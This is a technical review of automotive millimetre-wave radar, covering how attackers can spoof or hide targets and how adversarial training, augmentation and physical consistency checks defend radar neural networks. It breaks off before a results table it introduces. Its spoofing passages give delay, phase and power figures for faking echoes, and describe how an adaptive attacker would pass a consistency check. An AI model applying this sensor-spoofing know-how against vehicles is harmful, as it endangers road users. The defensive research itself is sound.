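# Defending deep radar models with adversarial training and physical consistency checks

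## How automotive radar measures the world and how it can be deceived

Automotive radar transmits radio waves and analyses the echoes to find how far away objects are, how fast they approach or recede, and in which direction they lie. Cars use it for adaptive cruise control, emergency braking and blind-spot warning, partly because it works in fog, rain and darkness. Most of these sensors are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars, which transmit repeated frequency sweeps between 76 and 81 GHz. At these frequencies, the wavelength is about 4 mm, so they are commonly called millimetre-wave radars.

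Neural networks now do much of the work of interpreting radar data, such as finding vehicles, telling pedestrians from cyclists, and estimating which way a car is heading. An attacker can therefore corrupt the measurement itself with a counterfeit echo, or make a small, carefully computed change to the data that causes the network to give a wrong answer. Engineers have responded with adversarial training and consistency checks. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs that have been altered, within a set limit, to make it err as badly as possible. Consistency checks test whether the measurements of one object agree with each other and with physics.

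### From a chirp to a range-Doppler map

Each frequency sweep, or chirp, rises linearly. An echo from distance d returns after a delay τ = 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the outgoing chirp has climbed to a higher frequency, and a mixer in the receiver outputs the difference between the two, the beat frequency f. For a chirp of slope S,

f = Sτ = 2Sd/c, so d = cf/(2S).

Several objects produce several beat frequencies at once. A Fourier transform separates them into range cells of width c/(2B), where B is the swept bandwidth.

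A radar that starts at 77 GHz and sweeps 1 GHz in 40 microseconds has a slope of 25 MHz per microsecond. Its starting frequency, bandwidth and sweep time are within the typical ranges in *Systems characteristics of automotive radars* (2018), a recommendation from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. A car 50 m ahead returns an echo after 333 nanoseconds, which gives a beat frequency of 8.3 MHz. The range cells are 15 cm wide.

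Velocity needs more than one chirp. A car approaching at 10 m/s moves 0.4 mm between one chirp and the next, far too little to shift it into another range cell. But the round trip shortens by 0.8 mm, about a fifth of the wavelength, and that turns the phase of the echo by 74°. The radar gets velocity from this phase change Δφ, the wavelength λ and the time T between chirps:

v = λΔφ/(4πT).

A second Fourier transform, across all the chirps in a frame, separates objects at the same distance that move at different speeds. With 128 chirps, the frame lasts 5.1 milliseconds and resolves velocities 0.38 m/s apart. *CARRADA Dataset* (2020) describes a public dataset whose radar has similar cells, 0.20 m in range and 0.42 m/s in velocity. Phase repeats every full turn, which makes a velocity beyond about ±24 m/s indistinguishable from a slower one in the 128-chirp frame without additional processing.

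This Doppler velocity comes from phase within a single frame. Range rate is the same physical quantity, calculated from the change in measured distance between frames. The approaching car moves only 5 cm during the 5.1 ms frame, a third of a range cell, so a usable range rate requires several frames. For a real object, the two values should agree within measurement error.

The two transforms together yield the range-Doppler map, a grid of received power by distance and radial velocity. The radar finds direction by comparing the echo's phase at different antennas. If two receivers are a distance l apart, an echo arriving at angle θ reaches one slightly later than the other, and the phase difference Δφ gives θ = arcsin(λΔφ/(2πl)). At half-wavelength spacing, a phase difference of 90° means the object is 30° off the axis. A third transform across the antennas turns the map into a block of data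 indexed by range, azimuth and Doppler. Yao, Guan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* that radar is weakest at measuring angle. By the resolution formula they give, eight receivers at half-wavelength spacing can separate only objects that are at least about 14° apart.

### Echo strength and the detection threshold

How much power comes back follows from the two-way radar equation:

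Pᵣ = Pₜ Gₜ Gᵣ λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴).

Here Pₜ is the transmitted power, Gₜ and Gᵣ are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas, R is the distance to the object, and σ is the radar cross-section (RCS), a measure in square metres of how strongly the object reflects radar. R is raised to the fourth power because the wave spreads out on its way to the object and the echo spreads out again on its way back. RCS varies with material, shape, viewing direction and frequency. For example, a car can reflect very differently when seen from the side than at a slant.

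An earlier ITU report, *Systems characteristics and compatibility of automotive radars* (2014), supplies inputs for a worked case: 10 milliwatts of transmitted power (10 dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt), antenna gains of 23 and 16 dB, an RCS of 1 m² for a car and 0.0316 m² for a pedestrian. At 77 GHz and 50 m, the car's echo arrives at

10 + 23 + 16 − 48.2 − 33.0 − 68.0 + 0 = −100.1 dBm,

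where the last four terms stand for λ², (4π)³, R⁴ and σ. That is about a tenth of a picowatt. The pedestrian's echo is 15 dB weaker, a factor of 32, and every doubling of distance costs another 12 dB.

The radar reports such an echo only if its detector registers it. The usual method is constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which slides a window across the map and sets the threshold for each cell from the noise around it. The cell under test is in the middle of the window, with a few guard cells next to it and the reference cells beyond those. The detector ignores the guard cells because a strong echo spills into them. In the simplest version, cell averaging, the detector multiplies the mean power of the N reference cells by a factor α and declares a detection if the power in the tested cell exceeds the product. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*,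 give the factor for a chosen false-alarm probability p as α = N(p^(−1/N) − 1). With 16 reference cells and p of one in a million, α is about 22, so an echo must be 13 dB above the local average to be detected.

If an echo's strength fluctuates at random from frame to frame, as radar engineers commonly assume, the same statistics give the chance of detecting it as (1 + α/(N(1 + SNR)))^(−N), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, not in decibels. The table applies this formula to a 128-chirp frame, with the 12 dB receiver noise figure from ITU's 2018 recommendation. The same recommendation gives a typical receiver bandwidth of 10 MHz, which limits the example radar to echoes from within 60 m. The rows for 100 m therefore assume a chirp half as steep (0.5 GHz in 40 microseconds), which doubles the maximum range and the width of the range cells but leaves the echo power and the noise in each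 cell unchanged.

| Target | Echo power | SNR after one frame | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 50 m | −100.1 dBm | 39.0 dB | 99.7% |
| Pedestrian, 50 m | −115.1 dBm | 24.0 dB | 92% |
| Car, 100 m | −112.2 dBm | 26.9 dB | 96% |
| Pedestrian, 100 m | −127.2 dBm | 11.9 dB | 28% |

These values assume a dry, empty road and a lossless receiver, so real ones will be lower. The gap between the rows matters most, and traffic widens it. If a car stands in the reference cells beside a pedestrian, it raises the average and therefore the threshold, and the radar may miss the pedestrian. Ordered-statistic CFAR reduces this problem by using the k-th smallest reference cell instead of the mean. Even so, according to *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022), CFAR filtering loses small, weakly reflecting signatures, such as those of pedestrians. A pedestrian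 can therefore be a marginal detection before any defence against attackers has run.

The detections that pass the threshold form a point cloud, a sparse list of points with position, velocity and strength. Clustering then groups neighbouring points and drops isolated ones. In the processing chain that *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) describes, a tracking filter finally links detections from frame to frame into objects with smoothed positions and velocities.

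### Where a neural network enters

A network can take over at almost any of these steps. The earliest option is to give it the raw samples from the receiver, and *4D Millimeter-Wave Radar in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes designs in which learned, complex-valued layers replace the Fourier transforms. More commonly, the network receives the range-Doppler map, or the full block with azimuth, and processes it much like a photograph. Yao and colleagues list adaptations of image networks such as Faster R-CNN, ResNet and U-Net. A network used this way usually replaces CFAR, and *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) presents the two as alternatives at this step.

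A network may also run after CFAR. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) run CFAR and clustering twice, estimate angles, and pass the point cloud to a detector first developed for lidar, which outputs each vehicle's centre, size, heading and velocity. Classifiers of people and gestures often take a spectrogram instead, which shows how the Doppler content of an echo changes over time. Swinging arms and turning wheels leave characteristic traces known as micro-Doppler signatures.

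The network's place in the processing chain limits what a defence can check. If the network takes a point cloud as input, a check can discard suspicious points before they reach it. A network that works directly on the map keeps faint echoes that CFAR would have deleted, but there is no list of detections to check until the network produces one. Engert and colleagues work from single frames because an object that appears suddenly just before a crash may leave no time for a track to form. A check that needs several frames is of little use in that case.

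### Ways to deceive the radar

Attacks differ first in what they aim to achieve. An attacker may add a false target, a detection where no such object exists; move a real object to a wrong distance, speed or angle; hide a real object; or leave it visible and make the network misclassify it, say a pedestrian as a cyclist. (Radars also produce false detections with no attacker present, when an echo bounces off a wall or another vehicle. These are multipath ghosts.)

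An attacker's method matters as much as the goal. The attacker can change stored data, transmit a radio signal, or place an object in the scene, such as a reflector, a patterned patch, or a modulated tag that varies its reflection over time.

A transmitted attack imitates an echo. On the example radar, delaying a copy of the chirp by an extra 133 nanoseconds puts the false target 20 m farther away, and advancing its phase by 74° from each chirp to the next gives it an apparent speed of 10 m/s. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, note that an attacker who controls arrival time and frequency offset can place a fake object at any range and velocity. Because the electronics let the attacker set delay and phase independently, the phase advance may not match the way the delay changes over successive frames. A careless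 attacker will get one of them wrong, and consistency checks look for the resulting mismatch.

An attacker needs little power because its signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while a radar echo weakens with the fourth power. To match the echo of the 1 m² car at 50 m, an attacker 50 m away with an antenna as good as the radar's needs roughly 1/31,000 of the radar's transmitted power. Getting the timing right is harder. The receiver filters out beat frequencies beyond about 10 MHz, so on the example radar with its original chirp, the false chirp must arrive within a window of 0.4 microseconds to register. Every nanosecond of error moves the false target by 15 cm. Graff and Humphreys showed in simulation how a spoofer could learn the victim's chirp pattern by listening. Ordean and Garcia carried out a wireless attack at 77 GHz without synchronising to the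 victim.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, list the practical limits for each attack goal. Hiding an object takes a signal strong enough to saturate the victim's receiver. Shifting a target's apparent angle requires precise control of the false signal's direction of arrival, and moving a target requires a continuous sequence of false signals. Passive tags need no transmitter and can both create and hide detections. A plain reflector poses a different problem for a defender. It is where the radar places it, so its range and Doppler velocity agree, and the only deception is about what the object is.

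Much of the machine-learning literature instead studies small changes to a network's input. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*: for a network f and an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than a limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). In the laboratory, x is often a stored spectrogram or range-Doppler map, and the researcher adds δ cell by cell. Of the attacks described above, this corresponds to causing misclassification, or hiding an object from a detector, by changing stored data. Taken literally, it requires an attacker with access to the vehicle's electronics between the sensor and the network.

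A perturbation bounded by ε is a poor model of a radio attack, because it allows changes a transmitter cannot make and excludes some that it can. A transmitter cannot set individual cells. Its signal passes through the mixer and the transforms, spreads into neighbouring cells and combines with the real echoes in a way that depends on their relative phase, which the attacker may not know. But the changes it causes can exceed ε. A false target 20 dB above the noise multiplies the power in its cells by a hundred, far more than ε normally permits. A network that resists every perturbation below ε may still accept a well-made false target because it looks just like a real one.

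### What a defence changes, and how to score it

Adversarial training changes only the network's weights, while a consistency check filters the network's inputs or outputs without changing them. The method of Engert and colleagues checks outputs, though they designed it to correct ordinary prediction errors, not to stop attacks. It takes the vehicle box that the network predicts, computes the echoes that such a vehicle should produce, compares them with the measured point cloud, and rotates the box until the mismatch is smallest. On 1,192 real frames, this improved heading accuracy by about 19% without retraining.

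Several rates describe how well such systems work. Detection probability is the share of genuine targets that the radar reports. False-alarm probability is the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold in a given cell. The example radar's 60 m deep map has about 51,000 cells, so at 20 frames a second, a false-alarm probability of one in a million would produce roughly one false alarm every second before clustering and tracking. A false rejection is a genuine target that a defence discards. The attacker's success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal despite the defence.

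That last rate means little without knowing what the attacker knew. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it. An attacker who knows the victim's waveform well enough to reproduce its chirps perfectly may still not know that a check exists. If the check compares Doppler velocity with range rate, an adaptive attacker simulating an approach at 10 m/s would also shorten the delay by 3.3 nanoseconds per frame, at 20 frames a second, so that the two measurements agree. Results against attackers who ignore the defence show little beyond how it handles today's crude attempts.

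False rejections add to the radar's existing misses. If the radar detects a pedestrian at 50 m in 92% of frames and a check wrongly discards 5% of those detections, the pedestrian is still detected in about 87% of frames. A check that rejects faint or erratic echoes more readily will discard more than 5% of pedestrian detections and a smaller share of car detections, and a single rate averaged over all traffic would not show this difference.

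## Adversarial training of radar networks

Adversarial training fits a network to inputs altered to mislead it. It requires no changes to the radar, its waveform or its signal processing, and the trained network runs as fast as before. The network learns to resist the alterations that the training algorithm is allowed to make, but in much of the radar research, no transmitter or reflector could produce those alterations.

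### The min-max objective

Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an input such as a spectrogram, and y for its correct label. The loss L(θ, x, y) grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For a recording of someone walking, the loss is 0.11 if the network gives "walking" a probability of 0.9, and 3.9 if it gives 0.02.

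Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the training data, δ is the change to the input, and S, the allowed set, contains every change the attacker may make. Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, use this objective for a short-range radar. Like most researchers, they let S contain every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.

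### Projected gradient descent on a spectrogram

Researchers cannot solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name takes steps to increase the loss. Suppose the input is a spectrogram with 128 Doppler bins and 128 time steps, and each cell holds a real and an imaginary part, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Let ε be 0.1 and the step size α be 0.025.

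1. The algorithm runs the network on the spectrogram, computes the loss, and works backwards to the input. This gives the gradient: one derivative for each of the 32,768 numbers, equal to the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose.
2. It keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves each number by 0.025 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It projects the result back onto the allowed set. A number that started at 0.40 and has risen four times stands at 0.50. A fifth rise would take it to 0.525, outside the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.50.
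4. After some 20 rounds of these steps, training takes the altered spectrogram with its original label and updates the weights to lower the loss on it.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and η for the learning rate, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

and the weight update after the last round, T, is θ ← θ − η∇θL(θ, x_T, y). The next batch of examples meets different weights, so the algorithm has to search afresh.

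For small changes, the loss rises by the sum of each derivative times the change in its number. If every number may move by at most ε, the signed step maximizes this sum by moving each number the full ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the derivatives' absolute values. The attack is strong because it can set tens of thousands of numbers independently. With ε = 0.1 and an average absolute derivative of only 0.001 across 32,768 numbers, the loss rises by 0.1 × 0.001 × 32,768, or 3.3, which is enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to about 0.03.

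Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a perturbation that produces a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. A network that withstands a 20-step PGD attack may still fail against an attack with more steps or a better starting point.

### What training achieved on spectrograms of people

The clearest radar measurements come from Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*. They used a public set of 1,752 FMCW recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. They used half the recordings for training, a quarter for validation and the remaining 438 for testing. They fed spectrograms of the size described above to two convolutional networks, a larger Model A and a smaller Model B. Their PGD attack took 20 steps with a perturbation limit of ±0.1. They also shifted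 each spectrogram in time by up to 20 columns and scored the network at the worst shift.

| Network and input | Training | Unaltered | Under PGD | Worst time shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, spectrogram | Standard | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| Model A, spectrogram | Adversarial | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| Model B, spectrogram | Standard | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| Model B, spectrogram | Adversarial | 84% | 40% | 78% |
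| Model A, cadence-velocity diagram | Standard | 88% | 58% | 85% |
| Model A, cadence-velocity diagram | Adversarial | 87% | 81% | 83% |
| Model B, cadence-velocity diagram | Standard | 85% | 27% | 86% |
| Model B, cadence-velocity diagram | Adversarial | 87% | 80% | 86% |

On spectrograms, the attack fooled both conventionally trained networks on every test recording. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 20% for Model A and 40% for Model B. Model A was still little better than guessing, which would be right 17% of the time with six equally common activities. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings, by 7 percentage points for Model A and 5 for Model B. With 438 test recordings, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but a loss of 7 probably isn't. These averages do not show whether accuracy fell most on faint or slow movements.

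Those figures are for an attacker who can compute gradients on the victim's own network. Czerkawski and colleagues also tested examples computed on the other architecture, and adversarial training worked better against these. Examples made against the standard Model B cut the standard Model A's accuracy from 86% to 39%, but the adversarially trained Model A's only from 79% to 74%. Examples made against the standard Model A cut the standard Model B from 89% to 41% and the adversarially trained Model B from 84% to 63%. An attacker can do better by adversarially training the network used to make the examples. Examples from an adversarially trained Model B cut the adversarially trained Model A to 56%.

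### The cadence-velocity diagram

A much larger improvement came from changing the input. The cadence-velocity diagram takes the spectrogram X(t, v), applies a Fourier transform along time for each velocity v, and keeps only the magnitude:

C(k, v) = | Σₜ X(t, v) e^(−2πikt/N) |.

N is the number of time steps, and k counts how many times a pattern repeats within the recording. A walker's legs swing at a steady rate and produce a peak at that rate. If the whole movement starts s steps later, each term is multiplied by e^(−2πiks/N), whose magnitude is 1, so the diagram stays the same apart from effects at the edges of the recording. The network can therefore no longer memorise when a movement happened.

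This input alone raised Model A's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 58% and Model B's from 0% to 27%. Adding adversarial training brought both to about 80%, with no noticeable loss of accuracy on unaltered recordings. Adversarial examples computed on one architecture transferred poorly to the other, whose accuracy rarely fell below 80%.

The comparison between the two inputs is uncertain, though, because Czerkawski and colleagues do not specify whether the limit of 0.1 applied to the spectrogram or to the finished diagram. Changes of 0.1 in each of 128 time steps can add up to a change of more than 12 in one cell of the diagram, before any rescaling. If the limit applied to the diagram itself, the attacker was therefore far more constrained than in the spectrogram tests. The gains from adversarial training within the same input, from 58% to 81% and from 27% to 80%, do not depend on where the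 limit applied.

The diagram is also slow for road use. It relies on repeated movement, so recognising a pedestrian's gait takes about a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

### Which changes the attacker may make

Limiting the change to each cell is a convention borrowed from work on photographs, and it allows some unrealistic attacks on radar. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, attacked networks that recognise hand gestures from sequences of 50 range-Doppler maps. When a gesture takes fewer than 50 frames, the software pads the sequence with a standard frame. Altering only this padding could change the network's prediction. The software adds the padding after reception, so no radio signal could alter it. Adversarial training on such changes would use some of the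 network's capacity to protect against an attacker with access to the computer.

Compare what a transmitter adds to a range-Doppler map. One delayed copy of the chirp produces

δ(r, v) = a e^(iψ) W(r − r₀) V(v − v₀),

where r₀ and v₀ are the false target's distance and velocity, a its amplitude and ψ its phase. W and V are the peak shapes that the two Fourier transforms give to any echo, and the attacker cannot change them. Four numbers therefore determine the change in all 51,000 or so cells of the example radar's map. An attacker who controls the gain and phase of each of the 128 chirps can shape the whole velocity profile at one distance, but the same profile then spills into neighbouring distances.

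Most networks see power, and where the false signal meets a genuine one, the power in a cell is

|X + δ|² = |X|² + |δ|² + 2 Re(X*δ),

where X is the genuine signal and X* its complex conjugate. The last term carries the dependence on relative phase. If the two signals are equally strong, the total can be anything from zero to four times the power of the genuine echo. A realistic allowed set should therefore treat ψ as random and let the attacker optimise only the average effect.

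Researchers in synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images of the ground from aircraft or satellites, have gone further in this direction. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) rejects pixel changes because an attacker on the ground can hardly break into the radar. The attacker can, however, place a few reflecting objects near the target, so the method uses only images that such objects would produce according to a scattering model. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) likewise optimises the physical parameters of added scatterers, and the resulting examples are intended for training robust networks as well as for attacking them.

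Point clouds need another allowed set. According to *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023), an attacker may add, shift or remove points, and existing defences generalise poorly from one kind of attack to another. For radar, these operations are not independent, because the points come from CFAR detection. The example radar detects the pedestrian at 50 m in 92% of frames. A false target 20 dB above the noise, confined to one of the 16 reference cells, raises the local average about sevenfold and cuts the chance of detection to about 53%, so adding one point can remove another. An allowed set that moves points freely contains many clouds that no radar would output, and it gives no special weight to the cloud where the false target appears and the pedestrian is missing.

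Defining the set at the level of the waveform avoids these problems, because the radar's processing turns the attacker's signal into the network's input. Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, did this for the kind of scanner used on airport passengers. Their attacker sends back the scanner's chirp with a fixed frequency offset and chooses a gain and phase for each of 31,250 antenna positions, within a power limit. Every step of the image reconstruction is differentiable, so the attacker can use gradients of the image to choose the gains and phases. They used this method to attack imaging algorithms and did not train a defence. But the Fourier transforms in a car radar are also differentiable, so the same calculation could be used for the inner maximization in adversarial training. CFAR detection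 is harder to include because its yes-or-no threshold blocks gradients.

Even with a perfect allowed set, adversarial training cannot teach a network to distinguish a real car from a false target that exactly copies its echo. If the set includes such copies, the training data contains identical maps with opposite labels, one with a car at 40 m and one without. The network minimizes its average loss by giving both an intermediate probability, which lowers its confidence in real cars. Distinguishing the two requires information from outside the map.

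### Stronger attacks, other distortions, other radars

Czerkawski and colleagues report only one attack strength, so their results don't show what happens beyond ±0.1. Guesmi and Alouani tested stronger attacks on an ultra-wideband radar, a type that sends pulses a few nanoseconds long. Theirs operates at 3 to 4 GHz and has a useful range of 6 to 10 m. Their network classifies raw echoes of 660 samples as cars, pedestrians, cyclists or trams with 99.3% accuracy.

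Without a defence, PGD with ε = 0.002 made the network misclassify 87% of the test signals when the noise lined up exactly with the echo. A random delay reduced the success rate to 1%. Guesmi and Alouani then designed noise that a real transmitter might use. They optimised a single pattern for all inputs over random delays, and restricted it to the frequency band of genuine echoes so that a filter would not remove it. At ε = 0.05, it succeeded 84% of the time. They also limited its duration to make it harder to notice.

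The defence trained the network against PGD with ε = 0.002, a step of 0.0005 and 20 steps. Accuracy on clean signals stayed at 99%. The training weakened single short bursts at low amplitude, but larger amplitudes practically bypassed it, and so did a burst that the attacker repeated continuously. This is to be expected, since the noise that reached 84% against the undefended network had 25 times the amplitude used in training, or about 28 dB more power. The training also targeted an attack that a small timing error defeats even without a defence.

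The training may also have been weaker than it could have been. In Guesmi and Alouani's tests on the undefended network, a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, beat PGD at the smallest limits, by 64% to 50% at ε = 0.001 and by 93% to 87% at 0.002. A well-tuned multi-step attack like PGD should do at least as well as a single-step one. If the same PGD code generated the training examples, they did not include the worst cases the network was meant to learn from. Better training might therefore protect the network against somewhat larger perturbations, though probably not at 25 times the amplitude.

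Robustness to one distortion does not carry over to others, either. In the table above, adversarial training lowered Model A's accuracy on spectrograms that start slightly early or late, from 76% to 58% at the worst shift, while Model B's accuracy stayed about the same. A time shift changes many cells by more than 0.1 but leaves the movement itself intact, so it falls outside the set of distortions that the network trained on. This result is more worrying for a working radar, because recordings start at arbitrary moments even when nobody is attacking.

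*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) examines networks that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Adversarial training on only one sensor's data often made these networks less robust, in some cases to attacks on the other sensor. Adversarial training on only the radar data may have the same effect in networks that combine radar with another sensor.

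There is no evidence on transfer between radars. Czerkawski and colleagues changed the network but kept one dataset, and Guesmi and Alouani used a single device. A different chirp, antenna or window function changes the peak shapes W and V, and therefore the patterns an attacker can produce. An engineer would have to repeat the training for each radar model and perhaps for each waveform it can switch to.

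### The cost of training

Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so a training batch with 20 steps needs about 21 times the usual computation. Guesmi and Alouani also needed 500 passes through the data, against 100 for standard training, for a total of roughly 105 times the computation. Their network has only about 90,000 parameters and 800 training examples, so the extra computation hardly mattered. A detector that normally trains for one day would take three and a half months at the same ratio, or three weeks if it needed no extra passes. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the method computationally expensive in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Single-step attacks would reduce the computation to about twice that of normal training, but the network might learn to resist only single-step attacks.

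### Radar on the road

In *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025) built R-PointNet, a classifier that takes radar points collected over a few frames and uses radar-specific features. They attacked it with a radar version of the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for a very small change that flips the label, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. On point clouds from recorded measurements, the attack dramatically degraded classification with perturbations too small to distinguish. The researchers conclude that the field needs defences.

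*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu et al., 2024) comes closest to a road test of retraining. Zhu and colleagues hid a car from camera, lidar and radar at once with two or three small metal-faced boards, whose positions, angles and colour patterns they had optimised. In simulated scenes based on KITTI, a public driving dataset, the car disappeared from all three sensors in 94% of frames. As a defence, they added a term to the training loss that penalises the influence of objects at the positions such an attack would choose, which they collected from 6,851 vehicles in the training data. After retraining, the attack still worked in 50% of frames, and the system detected every car when there was no attack.

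That result is encouraging for the principle, since the penalty concerns places where an attacker could really put a board, but it provides little evidence about radar networks. The radar part of the system that Zhu and colleagues attacked uses conventional signal processing, with no weights to retrain, so the improvement presumably came from the camera and lidar networks. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, by Tu, Li and colleagues, also tests detectors that use cameras and lidar. It too reports a significant gain against physically realisable attacks, from combining adversarial training with a step that removes noise from the network's internal features.

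No published experiment appears to have tested an adversarially trained road radar network against a working transmitter or a physical reflector. The available accuracy figures come from altering stored data, mostly indoor recordings or data from other types of radar. They show partial protection against changes within the size limit used in training and little protection against larger ones. They don't establish whether adversarial training would prevent a network from detecting a false car at 40 m.

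## Data augmentation, alone and with adversarial training

Data augmentation also trains a network on altered inputs, but it draws the alterations at random instead of searching for the worst one. The researcher chooses a set C of distortions that a working radar might meet, such as added noise or missing frames, and minimises the average loss over them:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, c(x), y) ], with c drawn at random from C.

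Data augmentation adds little computation to training, since it needs no gradients with respect to the input. It also aims at a different kind of robustness from adversarial training, and a network can have either kind without the other. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, define corruption robustness as a classifier's average performance over a set of distortions, and adversarial robustness as its performance under the worst small perturbation.

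### Distortions that a radar could produce

A sound augmentation changes the data the way a different scene or radar setting would, and the raw samples are the easiest place to do this. *Deep Radar Detector* (2019) starts from calibration recordings of targets at fixed distances and velocities, and moves those targets elsewhere by shifting the phase of each sample. For a sample at time t in chirp number m, the required factor is

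exp(i(2πΔf t + mΔφ)), with Δf = 2SΔd/c and Δφ = 4πΔvT/λ.

On the example radar, moving a target 20 m farther away requires a Δf of 3.3 MHz. The two shifts have the same effect as a spoofer's delay and phase advance. The phase shift leaves the echo's strength unchanged, but an echo moved from 50 m to 70 m should weaken by 5.8 dB while the receiver noise stays the same. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020) accounts for this in an augmentation method for 300 GHz radar images, which models how attenuation and resolution change with range and adds speckle noise and background shifts.

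When an augmentation changes a radar frame, the label often has to change too. Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, trained a network on a dataset of a million radar frames. Their augmentations swap left with right, or approaching with receding, and change the true positions or velocities to match. They never flip elevation, because the ground is always down. Compared with using all the augmentations, using none raised the test loss by 5.9%, and using only the flips and random changes of amplitude and phase raised it by 3.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the remaining augmentations, which include rescaling range and velocity.

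Many standard image augmentations have no such physical counterpart. Rotating a range-Doppler map by 90° swaps the distance and speed axes. Rotating a spectrogram by 180° reverses both time and the sign of velocity, so a recording of someone sitting down looks close to one of someone standing up but keeps its "sitting down" label.

In *Bootstrapping Autonomous Driving Radars with Self-Supervised Learning*, Hao, Alloulah and colleagues (2023) measured how data augmentation affects a car detector that reads maps of range and azimuth. They applied one augmentation at a time while pre-training the network on unlabelled data. Without any augmentation, the detector reached a mean average precision of 60.1 out of 100. Flipping the range axis, which puts the nearest objects farthest away, lowered this to 58.1, and blanking out random patches lowered it to 58.4. Rotating the map about the radar raised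 it to 61.4. An augmentation made for radar, which omits a random 10% of the antenna signals and shifts the phase of the others by up to 18°, raised it to 61.2. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the gains are less certain than the loss from the range flip. Hao and colleagues also count the left-right flip as helpful, although it scored 59.6.

### Nine corruptions and two datasets

Zhou, Yu and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of augmentation and adversarial training on radar. They used two datasets. The first, also used by Czerkawski and colleagues, contains 20 volunteers performing six indoor activities, recorded at 5.8 GHz. The second contains people in water floating, struggling or swimming one of three strokes, recorded at 77 GHz. It has about 600 samples per activity, cut from recordings of 20 or 40 seconds. After training the models, they distorted the test spectrograms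 in nine ways, each at three to five severities.

| Corruption | What it imitates | Severities |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler scaling | Movement in another direction | ×2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Doppler jitter | Shifting reflection points on the body | Shuffling within blocks 2 to 6 cells wide |
| Doppler resolution | Shorter Fourier transform | 64, 32 or 16 points, down from 128 |
| Time scaling | Faster or slower movement | ×0.5, 0.8, 1.4, 1.7 |
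| Dropped frames | Unreliable data connection | 10 to 50 time steps |
| Time resolution | Different analysis window | 256, 64, 32 or 16 samples, from 128 |
| Time masking | Person briefly hidden | Five levels |
| Raised background | Lower SNR | 5 to 30 dB |
| White noise | Interference and clutter | SNR of 5 to 15 dB |

Some of these augmentations go beyond what a person could do. Doppler velocity scales with the cosine of the angle between the movement and the line of sight, so a factor of 0.125 corresponds to someone moving at 83° to the line of sight, almost sideways. But no change of direction could double the Doppler velocity of a person already walking straight at the radar. Stretching time without changing Doppler is also physically inconsistent, because a person who makes the same movement in half the time moves every limb twice as fast.

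The score for each corruption is the corruption error (CE), which compares a model's errors with those of a baseline, adding up all severities:

CE = Σ(1 − Acc) / Σ(1 − Acc_base).

If the baseline misclassifies 20% of samples at low severity and 40% at high severity, and another model misclassifies 15% and 30%, the second model's CE is 0.75. The mCE is the mean CE over all nine corruptions. A relative version, RmCE, replaces each error rate with that model's drop in accuracy relative to unaltered data. Lower values are better for both mCE and RmCE.

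The baseline is ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. For adversarial training, Zhou, Yu and colleagues used PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 20 steps. Their spectrogram augmentation, borrowed from speech recognition, warps time and masks random stretches of time and frequency. Their image augmentation changes brightness and contrast, crops and resizes the image, and sometimes blurs it. The row "All three" gives the results for both augmentations combined with adversarial training.

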